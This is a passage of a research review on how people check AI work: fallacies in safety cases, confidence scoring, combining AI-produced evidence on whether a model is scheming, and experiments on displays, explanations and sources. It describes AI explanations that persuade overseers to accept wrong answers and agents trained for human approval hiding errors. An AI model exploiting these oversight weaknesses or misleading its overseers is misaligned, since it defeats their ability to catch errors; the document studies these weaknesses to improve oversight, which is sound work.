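Reviewers with less time may do much worse. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) says that reviewers who have to dig for the argument may end up checking the presentation instead of the reasoning. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that a safety case written only to satisfy a requirement is often written after the design decisions have been made and is prone to confirmation bias. It argues that better practice does not require new notations or tools.

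### Do maps and diagrams help people find flaws?

A course in drawing argument maps might make people better at finding flaws in an argument, but an overseer may only receive a map that an AI has drawn. Testing people who took such a course would not show whether reading a finished map helps an overseer find them.

Evidence on assurance cases is thin. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues report that two of them separately reviewed three real safety cases and together found 45 fallacies. In a case for letting aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, one reviewer flagged 15 fallacies and the other 18, but only 4 were the same. The overlap was small partly because one reviewer stopped marking a repeated error. But each reviewer also flagged two passages as ambiguous, and they chose different ones.

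The reviewers had read that case as a nine-page diagram. One part gave four premises for the claim that there was enough evidence that the flight crew training was valid. Three of these were only statements that someone had specified various aspects of the training. The boxes and lines made the argument look well supported, although most of the premises were irrelevant.

Both reviewers did catch a different error in another diagram, which showed an argument that European airspace was safe because each region was safe. The argument left out what happens when controllers in one region hand an aircraft over to the next. Software can fail in the same way when each component works but two of them use different units.

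Nobody had planted these fallacies, so there was no complete list of errors to check against, and the count leaves out any that both reviewers missed. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials of whether their list of fallacies would help students and engineers find errors, but they do not seem to have published any results. No published experiment seems to have planted fallacies in an assurance case and compared how many of them reviewers find when the case is a diagram and when it is prose.

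The closest experiments compare ways of presenting security risks. *Model comprehension for security risk assessment* found that people answered simple questions, and some complex ones, better from tables than from diagrams. *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models* (Volden-Freberg and Erdogan, 2019) compared symbols with text as labels for risks in a diagram. People understood both equally well but spent 23% less time per task with the symbols. These studies measured comprehension, not how well people find errors.

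Some researchers propose translating assurance cases into formal logic so that a computer can check them. Graydon reviewed 20 papers that propose this in some form and found no substantial evidence of a benefit in any of them. In his example, a program is given the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, and it derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The logic is valid, but "bank" has two meanings. None of the seven types of fallacy that Greenwell and colleagues found was purely a matter of logical form, so a program that checks only form could have missed them all.

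### Calculating confidence in a whole case

Another approach is to assign a number to each piece of evidence and calculate how much confidence the whole case deserves. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 techniques for doing this and found that 9 of them gave implausible results on some examples.

With six of the techniques, strong evidence about some claims could hide missing or contrary evidence about others. In one example, engineers had identified 21 hazards. When the evidence for one of them changed from good to very bad, the score for the whole system fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. Graydon and Holloway then grouped 19 of the other hazards into one, and the score fell to 0.079, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

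Another technique gave about 90% confidence that a system was safe when the analyst was 99.9% sure that the list of hazards was complete, and still gave 86% when the analyst was only 0.1% sure.

A calculation can still be useful for exploring what would happen if an assumption were false, as in the example of the three tests. But a score above some threshold is little reason to approve a system. Graydon and Holloway suggest first checking whether different analysts get similar scores from a technique, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

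### Combining research that AI has produced

The problem becomes more serious when AI produces most of the evidence. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, May 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next model is safe. Someone then has to combine the results into an overall probability that the next model is scheming. The paper argues that nobody has a satisfactory way to supervise this step, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

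In one example, agents write ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten might depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave, in which case an error in that theory would undermine them all. The overall estimate could then be far too confident, even if each paper was right about its own uncertainty.

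Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of such overlap:

- The agents may share training data and internal parameters.
- The human reviewers may share biases.
- The research may rely on the same methods and assumptions throughout.

Some overlaps are easy to find, such as two papers that use the same technique. A reviewer who compared the papers two at a time would miss others. For example, if you toss two coins, you learn nothing about whether they match by seeing only one, but you know once you see both.

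Human research has the same problem, but later work often exposes the mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that relying on later work is too risky here, because a dangerous model might be in use before anyone noticed the error. They also argue that AI research will contain more overlap, and that training agents to win human approval leaves the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. Existing methods for dividing a hard question into easier ones, including debate between AIs, do not solve the problem because they assume that the answers are easy to combine.

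The paper presents an argument and does not measure how overconfident such estimates would be. It suggests testing whether agents can make good predictions about events that are related to one another. It also mentions Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that attach probabilities to claims and the connections between them. Such a network can represent a shared assumption, but only if someone thinks to include it. Graydon and Holloway examined five techniques of this kind and found that three gave implausible results.

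The best reply is that an overseer only needs to know that a model's risk is below some limit to approve it, not the exact probability. A cautious estimate can establish that. In the three-test example, the number of dangerous models that pass all three tests can't be greater than the number that pass any single test. An overseer who counted the three tests as one would estimate the danger at 2.2%, which is above the true figure of 1.6%. This works even if nobody knows what the tests have in common.

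However, the overseer would need to know how often a single test misses a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues consider this another hard problem, because researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to see what it does. Even if the tests really were independent and the true figure was 0.09%, the cautious estimate would still be 2.2%, so the overseer might reject models that had been tested well.

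To justify a lower estimate, an AI would have to give reasons to think that its pieces of evidence would not all fail together. Relying on a few decisive experiments would leave less overlap, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that an overseer who lets an agent choose the experiments has to trust its choice. They also suggest that agents could condense a large body of research into a few new results that people have time to check. Another agent would test how much these results had captured by trying to predict the original conclusions from them alone. If the original papers all shared a false assumption, though, the condensed version could pass this test and still be wrong.

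## Experiments on how AI reasoning is displayed

A designer can change how an AI's solution looks on screen without changing its reasoning. Most experiments on the layout of proofs used only correct proofs. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have shown people both right and wrong AI solutions in different displays and recorded which errors they caught. Many of these studies use GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems that take several steps to solve.

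### Four displays of the same solution

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested four displays on 125 undergraduates at two US universities. One of their problems asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. A correct solution converts 60 inches to 5 feet and 120 inches to 10 feet, then multiplies them to get 50 square feet. A student might see the solution in any of these forms:

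- **Plain text:** The steps follow one another in ordinary paragraphs.
- **Interactive text:** The reader uses buttons to go through the steps one at a time.
- **Interactive code:** Each step is a line of simplified program code, such as "width = 10 × 6", and a panel keeps track of the values.
- **Interactive graph:** Boxes contain the given numbers and the results, and the lines between them stand for calculations.

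The three interactive displays also kept the problem and a short list of its key numbers on the left of the screen. Each quantity had its own color throughout the problem, the list and the solution. The researchers generated all four displays from one tagged version of each solution, so all four showed the same reasoning, including any error.

Each student used one display to judge ten solutions, each four to seven steps long, with no time limit. One solution was correct, and the other nine each had a different type of error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a bad unit conversion. Students who rejected a solution had to name the faulty step.

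| Display | Right verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Participants did significantly better on verdicts and on locating errors with each of the three interactive displays than with plain text. The time they took did not differ significantly between any two displays. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for verdicts, error localization and time, which is probably a copying error, but its pairwise comparisons of the displays do differ across the three measures.

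Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a display that only made students more suspicious would have raised the scores in the first column, which Zhou and colleagues describe as error detection. A student who rejected every solution without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than the score for any display. Each student saw only one correct solution, which gives about 31 verdicts on correct solutions per display, too few for a good estimate of false alarms.

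Localization, which is harder to guess, is better evidence, and the graph raised it by 19 percentage points.

The researchers also compared the displays for each of the nine types of error and found no significant differences, although the interactive displays usually scored somewhat higher. They take this to mean that the benefit applies to errors in general. However, each student saw only one error of each type, so these comparisons could easily have missed a moderate difference. It would be useful to know whether colors help with miscopied numbers but not with missing steps, which have no color or box to notice.

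### Six kinds of reasoning

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats with 50 people recruited through university classes. They changed the instructions they gave to the model, GPT-5, so the text itself differed from one format to another:

- **Direct answer:** The model answers without a request to show its reasoning.
- **Plain steps:** The model thinks "step by step".
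- **Several solutions:** The model solves the problem repeatedly and takes the most common answer.
- **Plan first:** The model writes a plan and then carries it out.
- **Subquestions:** The model splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order.
- **Template:** The model applies a general method for problems of that type.

Each person worked on either school arithmetic, factual questions that combine information from several passages, or logic problems. To test error detection, the researchers showed each person a single problem in all six formats, in random order, with errors planted in some of the versions.

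| Format | Errors noticed | Right step named | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| Several solutions | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 |
| Plan first | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
| Subquestions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

The third column includes only people who noticed an error and picked a step. Localization was 95.5% for plain steps and 57.1% for plan-first text, and the false alarm rates were 7.7% and 19.2%, respectively.

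People noticed more than 90% of the errors in every format, so the formats differed mainly in whether people could locate the error. The gap in false alarms between plain steps and plan-first text comes from three verdicts. A study would need roughly 140 verdicts on correct solutions in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Lim and colleagues also counted "I cannot determine" as reporting an error, so some of the false alarms may have come from people who were unsure.

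The gap in localization is harder to attribute to chance, but the researchers planted errors in only six plan-first solutions and six plain ones. If the errors in two of the plan-first solutions were hard to locate, that could explain most of the gap.

There is some sign of this. After naming the step they thought was wrong, people chose a description of the error. None of the 12 people who correctly identified the faulty step in a plan-first solution chose the description that matched the researchers' label, compared with 10 of 21 for plain steps. A plan-first solution may also contain the same mistake in both the plan and the calculation, and a reader could reasonably name either.

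### Why only one study favors structure

The two studies tested different kinds of structure. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and added aids that save the reader from searching, such as the original numbers in matching colors. Lim and colleagues added no such aids, and some of their formats gave readers more to search through. Checking a plan-first solution, for example, requires matching each part of the plan with the step that carries it out, which resembles the split-attention effect.

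The results for the other formats partly fit this explanation. Subquestions put each answer directly under its question, and people who picked a step in that format were right 19 times out of 21. Templates separate the general method from its use, and people who picked a step there were right only 12 times out of 23. But people were also poor at picking the right step in direct answers, which have no plan or template to match up.

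The plain formats also differed. Zhou and colleagues wanted to improve on long blocks of text, while Lim and colleagues' website already divided every solution into separate steps. So the format that did best in Lim and colleagues' study had one of the features that designers usually recommend.

Several other differences could matter:

- Zhou and colleagues' students judged ten different problems. Lim and colleagues' participants saw one problem six times, so anyone who had already read a correct version could spot an error by comparison.
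- For the factual questions, Lim and colleagues planted errors only in the subquestion and template formats, so the formats were not tested on the same mix of tasks.
- Lim and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, which was 27 of 140. This probably left the easier ones.

In both studies, many participants could have solved the problems themselves. An overseer who can't might depend much more on the display, or might be unable to find the errors in any display.

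A third study, *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026), had a model write each step so that a reader could check it without the rest. Each step gave its goal, the facts it relied on and its result, and readers could click on it to highlight the earlier steps it used. This is close to the format one would choose based on research on working memory, but it made the output about three times as long.

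In an online experiment, 37 people used this display and 43 read ordinary step-by-step text. Each person judged four solutions to school arithmetic problems, two of which were wrong. Participants judged 62% of solutions correctly with the structured display and 68% with ordinary text, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Of the 37 people with the structured display, 13 recognized either of the wrong solutions, compared with 24 of the 43 who read ordinary text. This difference could also be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that self-contained steps help. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefits.

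Researchers could test which features matter by writing each solution with and without a plan, then showing both versions with and without color links, and either all at once or one step at a time. All eight versions of a flawed solution would contain the same error in the same calculation. Each reader should see a problem only once, and the problems should be too hard for most readers to solve alone. The set should also include enough correct solutions to measure false alarms.

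If color links helped people locate errors both with and without a plan, Zhou and colleagues' result would apply more widely. If a plan made errors harder to locate even when the error was in the same place, Lim and colleagues' result would not be due to where they planted the errors. Zhou and colleagues' interactive text combines color with showing one step at a time, and the design would also separate the effects of the two.

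### Length, summaries and reasoning on demand

A designer must also decide how much reasoning to show. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people, mostly professionals, to judge AI answers to 15 questions from a critical-thinking test. Seven of the answers were wrong. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers grouped them as short, medium or long.

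People rejected wrong answers an estimated 54% of the time when the answers were of medium length, compared with 25% for short answers and 31% for long ones. They accepted correct answers between 71% and 81% of the time at every length.

This is weak evidence for a best length. Each question had an answer of only one length, and the seven wrong answers included an average of only two or three of each length. The medium-length ones may just have come from easier questions. Friedman and colleagues recommend a study that varies length while keeping the content the same.

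Another option is to hide the reasoning until the reader asks for it. In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people checked factual answers from an AI. One group saw the reasoning immediately, another saw it after a short delay, and a third had to press a button to see it. People accepted 89% of the answers when the reasoning appeared immediately, 95% when it was delayed and 88% when they had to press the button. These differences were not significant.

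The wording of the final sentence made more difference. People accepted 96% of the answers when the reasoning ended with a statement of confidence, compared with 84% when it ended with a statement of doubt.

Acceptance in this study does not measure whether people detected errors in the reasoning. In the paper's example, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the West Coast. The flawed version of the reasoning places Miami in California but still reaches that answer. Someone who accepts the answer is correct about Miami, even if they missed the error.

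Several participants asked for a summary of the reasoning first, with the option of opening the full version, and Sun and colleagues recommend this. Their experiment did not test it, because the button showed either all of the reasoning or none. Showing a summary first makes sense for saving time, but an overseer who reads only the summary can't catch an error that appears only in the full version.

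Very long reasoning raises a further problem for graphs. The solutions in Zhou and colleagues' study had at most seven steps, but a reasoning trace can have more than a hundred. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a system that draws a long trace as a graph and marks the steps that automatic checks have flagged. The 16 people who tried it rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating errors. The study had no comparison group, so the ratings don't show whether they found more errors than they would have in plain text.

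One user complained that once a step had many connections, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". The researchers also found that people could quickly deal with factual errors when the system supplied evidence, but subtle logical errors still took time and sometimes specialist knowledge. The automatic checks also added work, because wrongly flagging one step often led the system to flag later steps that depended on it.

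### Links to sources

A display can show readers the document text that an AI's answer came from. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested this with 162 people, who checked answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a standard search method had matched to the answer. The third saw an explanation by an AI that the researchers had told to justify the answer, though it sometimes disagreed with it.

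The last two columns of the table are estimates derived from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong.

| What readers could see | Time per answer | Right verdicts | Answers accepted | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% |
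| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% | about 2% |

People with the AI explanation caught about half as many errors as the others. They also raised fewer false alarms, which partly offset the missed errors, and the groups did not differ significantly in their overall share of correct verdicts.

The matched paragraphs saved more than a quarter of the time without reducing the number of errors people caught, but they led to more false alarms. For answers that combined information from several parts of an article, people did best with the full article, though its advantage over the matched paragraphs was not statistically significant. Three paragraphs may leave out something the reader needs.

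In a controlled experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on AI answers, while sources made them rely less on incorrect ones.

A link to a source helps only if the reader opens it and the source supports the claim. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes earlier research in which people tended to trust output with references even when the references were irrelevant or made up. Readers can spot such references more easily when the display shows the cited passage instead of only a number or a title.

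Designers can also encourage people to look at sources. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, added visible signs of verification to a tool for writing climate stories. People looked at citations and sources more often and reported more trust. The added trust is an improvement only if people also catch claims that the sources don't support.

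### What readers prefer

In Zhou and colleagues' study, the displays with better results mostly got better ratings. Students gave the graph the highest ratings for understanding and for finding errors, and plain text got the lowest overall satisfaction. Each student used only one display, so no student was comparing them. Students who used interactive text were the most willing to study with their display in future, although they were the least successful at locating errors among the three interactive display groups.

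In the other studies, people's preferences were a worse guide to how well a display helped them check the AI's work. Schröppel's participants rated the structured display higher than ordinary text for ease of use (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and usefulness (5.83 against 5.43), although it did not help them judge solutions. In Irons and colleagues' study, people rated the AI explanation 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness and the full article 4.1, although they caught far fewer errors with the explanation than with the article.

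Lim and colleagues emphasize that people preferred plan-first text but performed better with plain steps. The preference was slight. Plan-first text got 13 of the 50 votes for the most helpful format overall, while plain steps and subquestions got 11 each. More specific questions brought out a clearer pattern:

| Question | Plain steps | Plan first | Subquestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest for detecting errors | 16 | 6 | 9 |
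| Easiest for locating errors | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| Most confidence in deciding whether to trust the reasoning | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| Best for evaluating a solution critically | 6 | 10 | 16 |

People were fairly good at judging which formats helped them find errors. The two formats that got the most votes for locating errors, plain steps and subquestions, were also the two in which people located errors best. Plan-first text did well on a separate measure, confidence.

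The mismatch may arise partly because people notice how much effort a display saves them but not which errors they missed. Someone who accepts a wrong solution after a quick, pleasant read has no reason to complain about the display. User ratings can help a designer find text that people struggle with, but measuring missed errors requires testing people on solutions already known to be wrong.

### The limits of planted errors

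Researchers plant errors so that they know exactly where each one is and can put the same one in every display. But a planted error often conflicts with the text around it. Friedman and colleagues changed only the conclusion and left the reasoning alone. Some participants noticed, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". When a model's error comes from a wrong interpretation of the problem, the error may instead run through every step, so the steps are consistent with one another.

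In the bathroom problem, a planted error might be a line that converts 60 inches to 6 feet. A reader can catch it by checking that line alone, and a graph makes the line easy to find. A model that misread the problem might instead treat the tiles as one foot wide and calculate 10 × 20 = 200 square feet. The arithmetic is right, so the reader has to compare it with the problem to find the mistake. A list of key numbers would help if it included the six-inch tile size, but the same model might write the list and repeat its mistake.

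Schröppel avoided this difficulty by using errors the model had made itself. Even with ordinary text, people were right only 68% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This figure can't be compared directly with the 73.5% in Zhou and colleagues' study, which had different participants and a much larger share of wrong solutions. One experiment could test both natural and planted errors with the same displays and readers.

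Neither kind of error was designed to be missed by readers using a particular display, for example by being placed in an assumption that has no box in the graph. The experiments therefore provide more evidence about finding ordinary mistakes than about soundness.

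## When explanations persuade without informing

In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who saw an AI's explanation of its answer caught about half as many errors as people who saw the source text. An explanation that makes people accept more wrong answers increases overreliance, even if it also helps them recognize correct ones.

### When a convincing explanation is weak evidence

Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and its explanations sound convincing for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 675 right ones and 200 wrong ones would have convincing explanations. A reader who finds an explanation convincing should be about 77% sure of the answer, hardly more than the 75% they could have assumed without reading it. If only 20% of the wrong answers had convincing explanations, the reader could be 93% sure.

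Current language models can write a fluent case for almost anything. The reader usually sees one explanation for one answer, so they can't tell how convincing the AI's explanation for a different answer would have been.

In early studies of explanations, people made better decisions with an AI that explained itself than they did alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in each of these studies, the AI would have done better still without the person. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have raised their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

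Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They had 1,626 people judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for an answer to the logic question.

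On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with them. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when an expert wrote them. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

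The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people did somewhat better with an explanation of its choice. People working alone would have avoided most of these mistakes, so the highlighted words may have made it obvious that the AI had misread the review.

### When checking is worth the effort

One theory is that people accept an AI's wrong answers because any explanation makes the AI seem more trustworthy. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose instead that people weigh, not always consciously, the pros and cons of doing the task themselves, checking the AI's answer, and accepting it unchecked.

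For example, suppose that an AI is right 80% of the time and that a wrong answer is as bad for the reader as 20 minutes of extra work. Suppose also that the reader can always find the right answer by doing the task alone or by checking the explanation. Accepting every answer unchecked is then as bad, on average, as 4 minutes of extra work.

| Task | Doing it alone | Checking the explanation | Accepting unchecked | Cheapest option |
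|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | Doing it or checking |
| Hard, with an explanation that is slow to check | 15 minutes | 12 minutes | 4 minutes | Accepting |
| Hard, with an explanation that is quick to check | 15 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | Checking |

The explanation reduces overreliance only in the last row. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that most earlier experiments resembled the cases in the other two rows, because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

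Across several studies, 731 people had to find the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, they followed wrong advice equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, they followed it less often when they had an explanation. The benefit was larger when the explanation was easier to understand, and people also followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer paid more. In the final study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to understand.

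Overseers who weigh the time a check takes against the time it saves have less reason to check an AI as it becomes more reliable. If the AI in the table were right 99% of the time and each mistake lost the overseer 20 minutes, accepting its answers unchecked would lose an average of 12 seconds per answer, so a two-minute check would not be worth the overseer's time. The check might still be worthwhile for the organization, because the same mistake could do much more harm to a hospital patient. An organization that wants its overseers to keep checking a reliable system may have to pay them for the errors they catch.

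*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer, and that describing how the AI reached the answer is not enough. For instance, the factors 83 and 97 let a reader verify that 8,051 is not prime, but an account of how the AI searched for them does not. Fok and Weld think that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

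Anyone can follow a proposed route through a maze and see whether it hits a wall. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied a task with no such check. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's suggestion, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most. The researchers focused on 14 biographies that the AI had got wrong, and measured how hard each one was by how much people disagreed about it without the AI's help.

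Highlighting made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong suggestion when the biography was easy. The benefit shrank as the biographies became harder, and for the hardest ones people accepted slightly more wrong suggestions with highlighting than without it, though the evidence for this increase is weak. The overall pattern was statistically significant for agreement with the AI (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118), and there were no significant differences within the easy, medium or hard biographies separately.

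Explanations helped more with hard mazes than easy ones, but more with easy biographies than hard ones. These results are compatible because the tasks were hard in different ways. A hard maze takes a long time to solve but has a clear solution, and a good explanation saves the work of finding it. A hard biography fits more than one profession, and highlighting a few words doesn't show which is right.

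An overseer may face both kinds of difficulty in one document. When a step in a long proof comes with its justification, the reader can check that justification without having had to find it, as with the maze. Judging whether the assumptions in a safety case are realistic is more like deciding whether someone is a professor or a physician.

### Convincingly wrong explanations

When an AI explains only why its answer is right, readers have to work out for themselves why it might be wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tried giving readers reasons both for and against. They asked 80 people to judge the truth of claims that others had written to be as misleading as possible. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false, in one of five conditions. The AI, a 2023 version of ChatGPT, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

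The table shows how often people reached the verdict given in the AI's ordinary explanation. Only people who saw that explanation knew its verdict.

| What people saw | Same verdict when the AI was right | Same verdict when the AI was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 51% | 10 points |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| The AI's explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 points |
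| The explanation and the passages | 87% | 57% | 30 points |
| AI arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 44% | 29 points |

The gap measures how well people told the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones. The explanation gave people some information, since the gap was larger with it than with the claim alone. But it also made them much more likely to share the AI's mistakes. People who saw the explanation were about as accurate overall as those who read the passages (74% and 73%) and took 1.0 minutes per claim instead of 2.5, so a company that measured only speed and accuracy would choose the explanation.

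Seeing arguments on both sides reduced agreement with the AI's wrong verdicts by 21 points, but it also reduced agreement with its right ones by 14. If accepting a wrong verdict is as bad as rejecting a right one, then by these figures showing both sides helps only when the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time. If accepting a wrong verdict is much worse, it helps at lower error rates too. The 40% is a rough estimate because each condition had only 16 people.

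One of the false claims was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history for games won. The AI argued for the claim by repeating that he ranks third, and against it by stating that he ranks fifth. A reader who knows nothing about baseball can't tell which is true. Torre's rank would be easy to look up, but people in this condition had no source to check.

When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. In one explanation, the AI called a claim false and then listed facts that supported it. When people saw arguments for both sides, 27% of their judgments rested on the two arguments reaching the same conclusion, because the AI had failed to defend the side it was assigned. Newer models write more consistent arguments, so their wrong explanations probably contain fewer of these clues.

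### A test with problems people could not solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used problems that most participants could not solve alone. They recruited high school graduates and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's most selective engineering colleges. Each person judged the AI's answers to eight problems, four of which were wrong, and received 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were five displays, with 25 people assigned to each:

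- the answer alone
- the answer with the model's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace
- the answer with an argument that it was right, which another model wrote afterwards
- the answer with arguments for and against it, also written afterwards

The paper reports precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong, these two figures also give the rate of false acceptance. With the reasoning trace, for example, people accepted 76 of every 100 right answers. Right answers made up 57.9% of everything they accepted, so out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers they accepted about 131 (76 ÷ 0.579). They therefore accepted about 55 of every 100 wrong answers.

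| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 points | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 points | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 points | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 60.4% |

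Another table in the paper gives false acceptance rates that differ from these by about one point at most and put the displays in nearly the same order.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this. People were equally accurate with the trace and the two-sided version, and the gap between how often they accepted right and wrong answers was the same. Even the one-sided argument doubled that gap compared with the answer alone. The two-sided version had the lowest rate of false acceptance, which may be what an overseer cares about most.

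The experiment was also too small to establish that difference. Each display received about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a comparison between two displays has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The two-sided version lowered false acceptance by 6.5 points compared with the answer alone and by about 12 points compared with the one-sided argument, but both differences could be due to chance. The researchers would have needed about 230 people for each display, instead of 25, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6.5 points. The clearest effect was that people with the trace accepted right answers 15 points more often than people with the answer alone. Even this is uncertain, because the study made many comparisons and each person contributed several judgments.

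The tie on accuracy also depends on half of the answers being wrong. If only 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would accept 47 wrong answers and reject 291 right ones with the two-sided version, compared with 55 and 216 with the trace. The two-sided version would therefore lead people to accept 8 fewer wrong answers but reject 75 more right ones.

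The paper's example of a two-sided explanation suggests why such explanations might raise false alarms. The AI had correctly calculated an integral. Its argument against the answer listed mistakes that someone could make, such as getting a sign wrong or forgetting to halve a result, but didn't claim that the AI had made any of them. A careful reader would notice this, but someone who couldn't follow the calculation might just see a long list of problems. Requiring each objection to name a specific line and state what is wrong with it would make empty objections easier to recognize.

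People's ratings were a poor guide to which display to use. They said the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases with the one-sided argument, which had the highest rate of false acceptance. The figure was 72% for the two-sided version and 57% for the trace, even though the trace was the only one the model generated before it answered. People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%). They gave these ratings after deciding about the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

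### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. An overseer who knows that an AI is usually right already has a reason to believe its answer, and may interpret everything else accordingly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments on this. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always correct, and it answered 75% of the questions correctly.

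In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They made a first guess, questioned the AI for as long as they wanted, and then gave a final answer. Half also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before questioning the AI.

People were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to the AI, which was below the AI's 75%. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, and the researchers found no significant benefit overall. When the AI was wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were more accurate. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it agrees with Si and colleagues' finding. Unlike Si and colleagues, they did not find that this improvement came with lower accuracy when the AI was right.

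In 72 cases, someone gave the right answer although the AI had originally chosen the wrong one. In 20 of these, the AI switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the person caught the AI contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from several questions. Recchia and colleagues warn that these strategies would not work on a model that was consistently wrong or that deceived people competently.

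The second experiment gave people much better conditions for checking. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read the AI's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of things to look up, which the same AI had written to help them check its answer.

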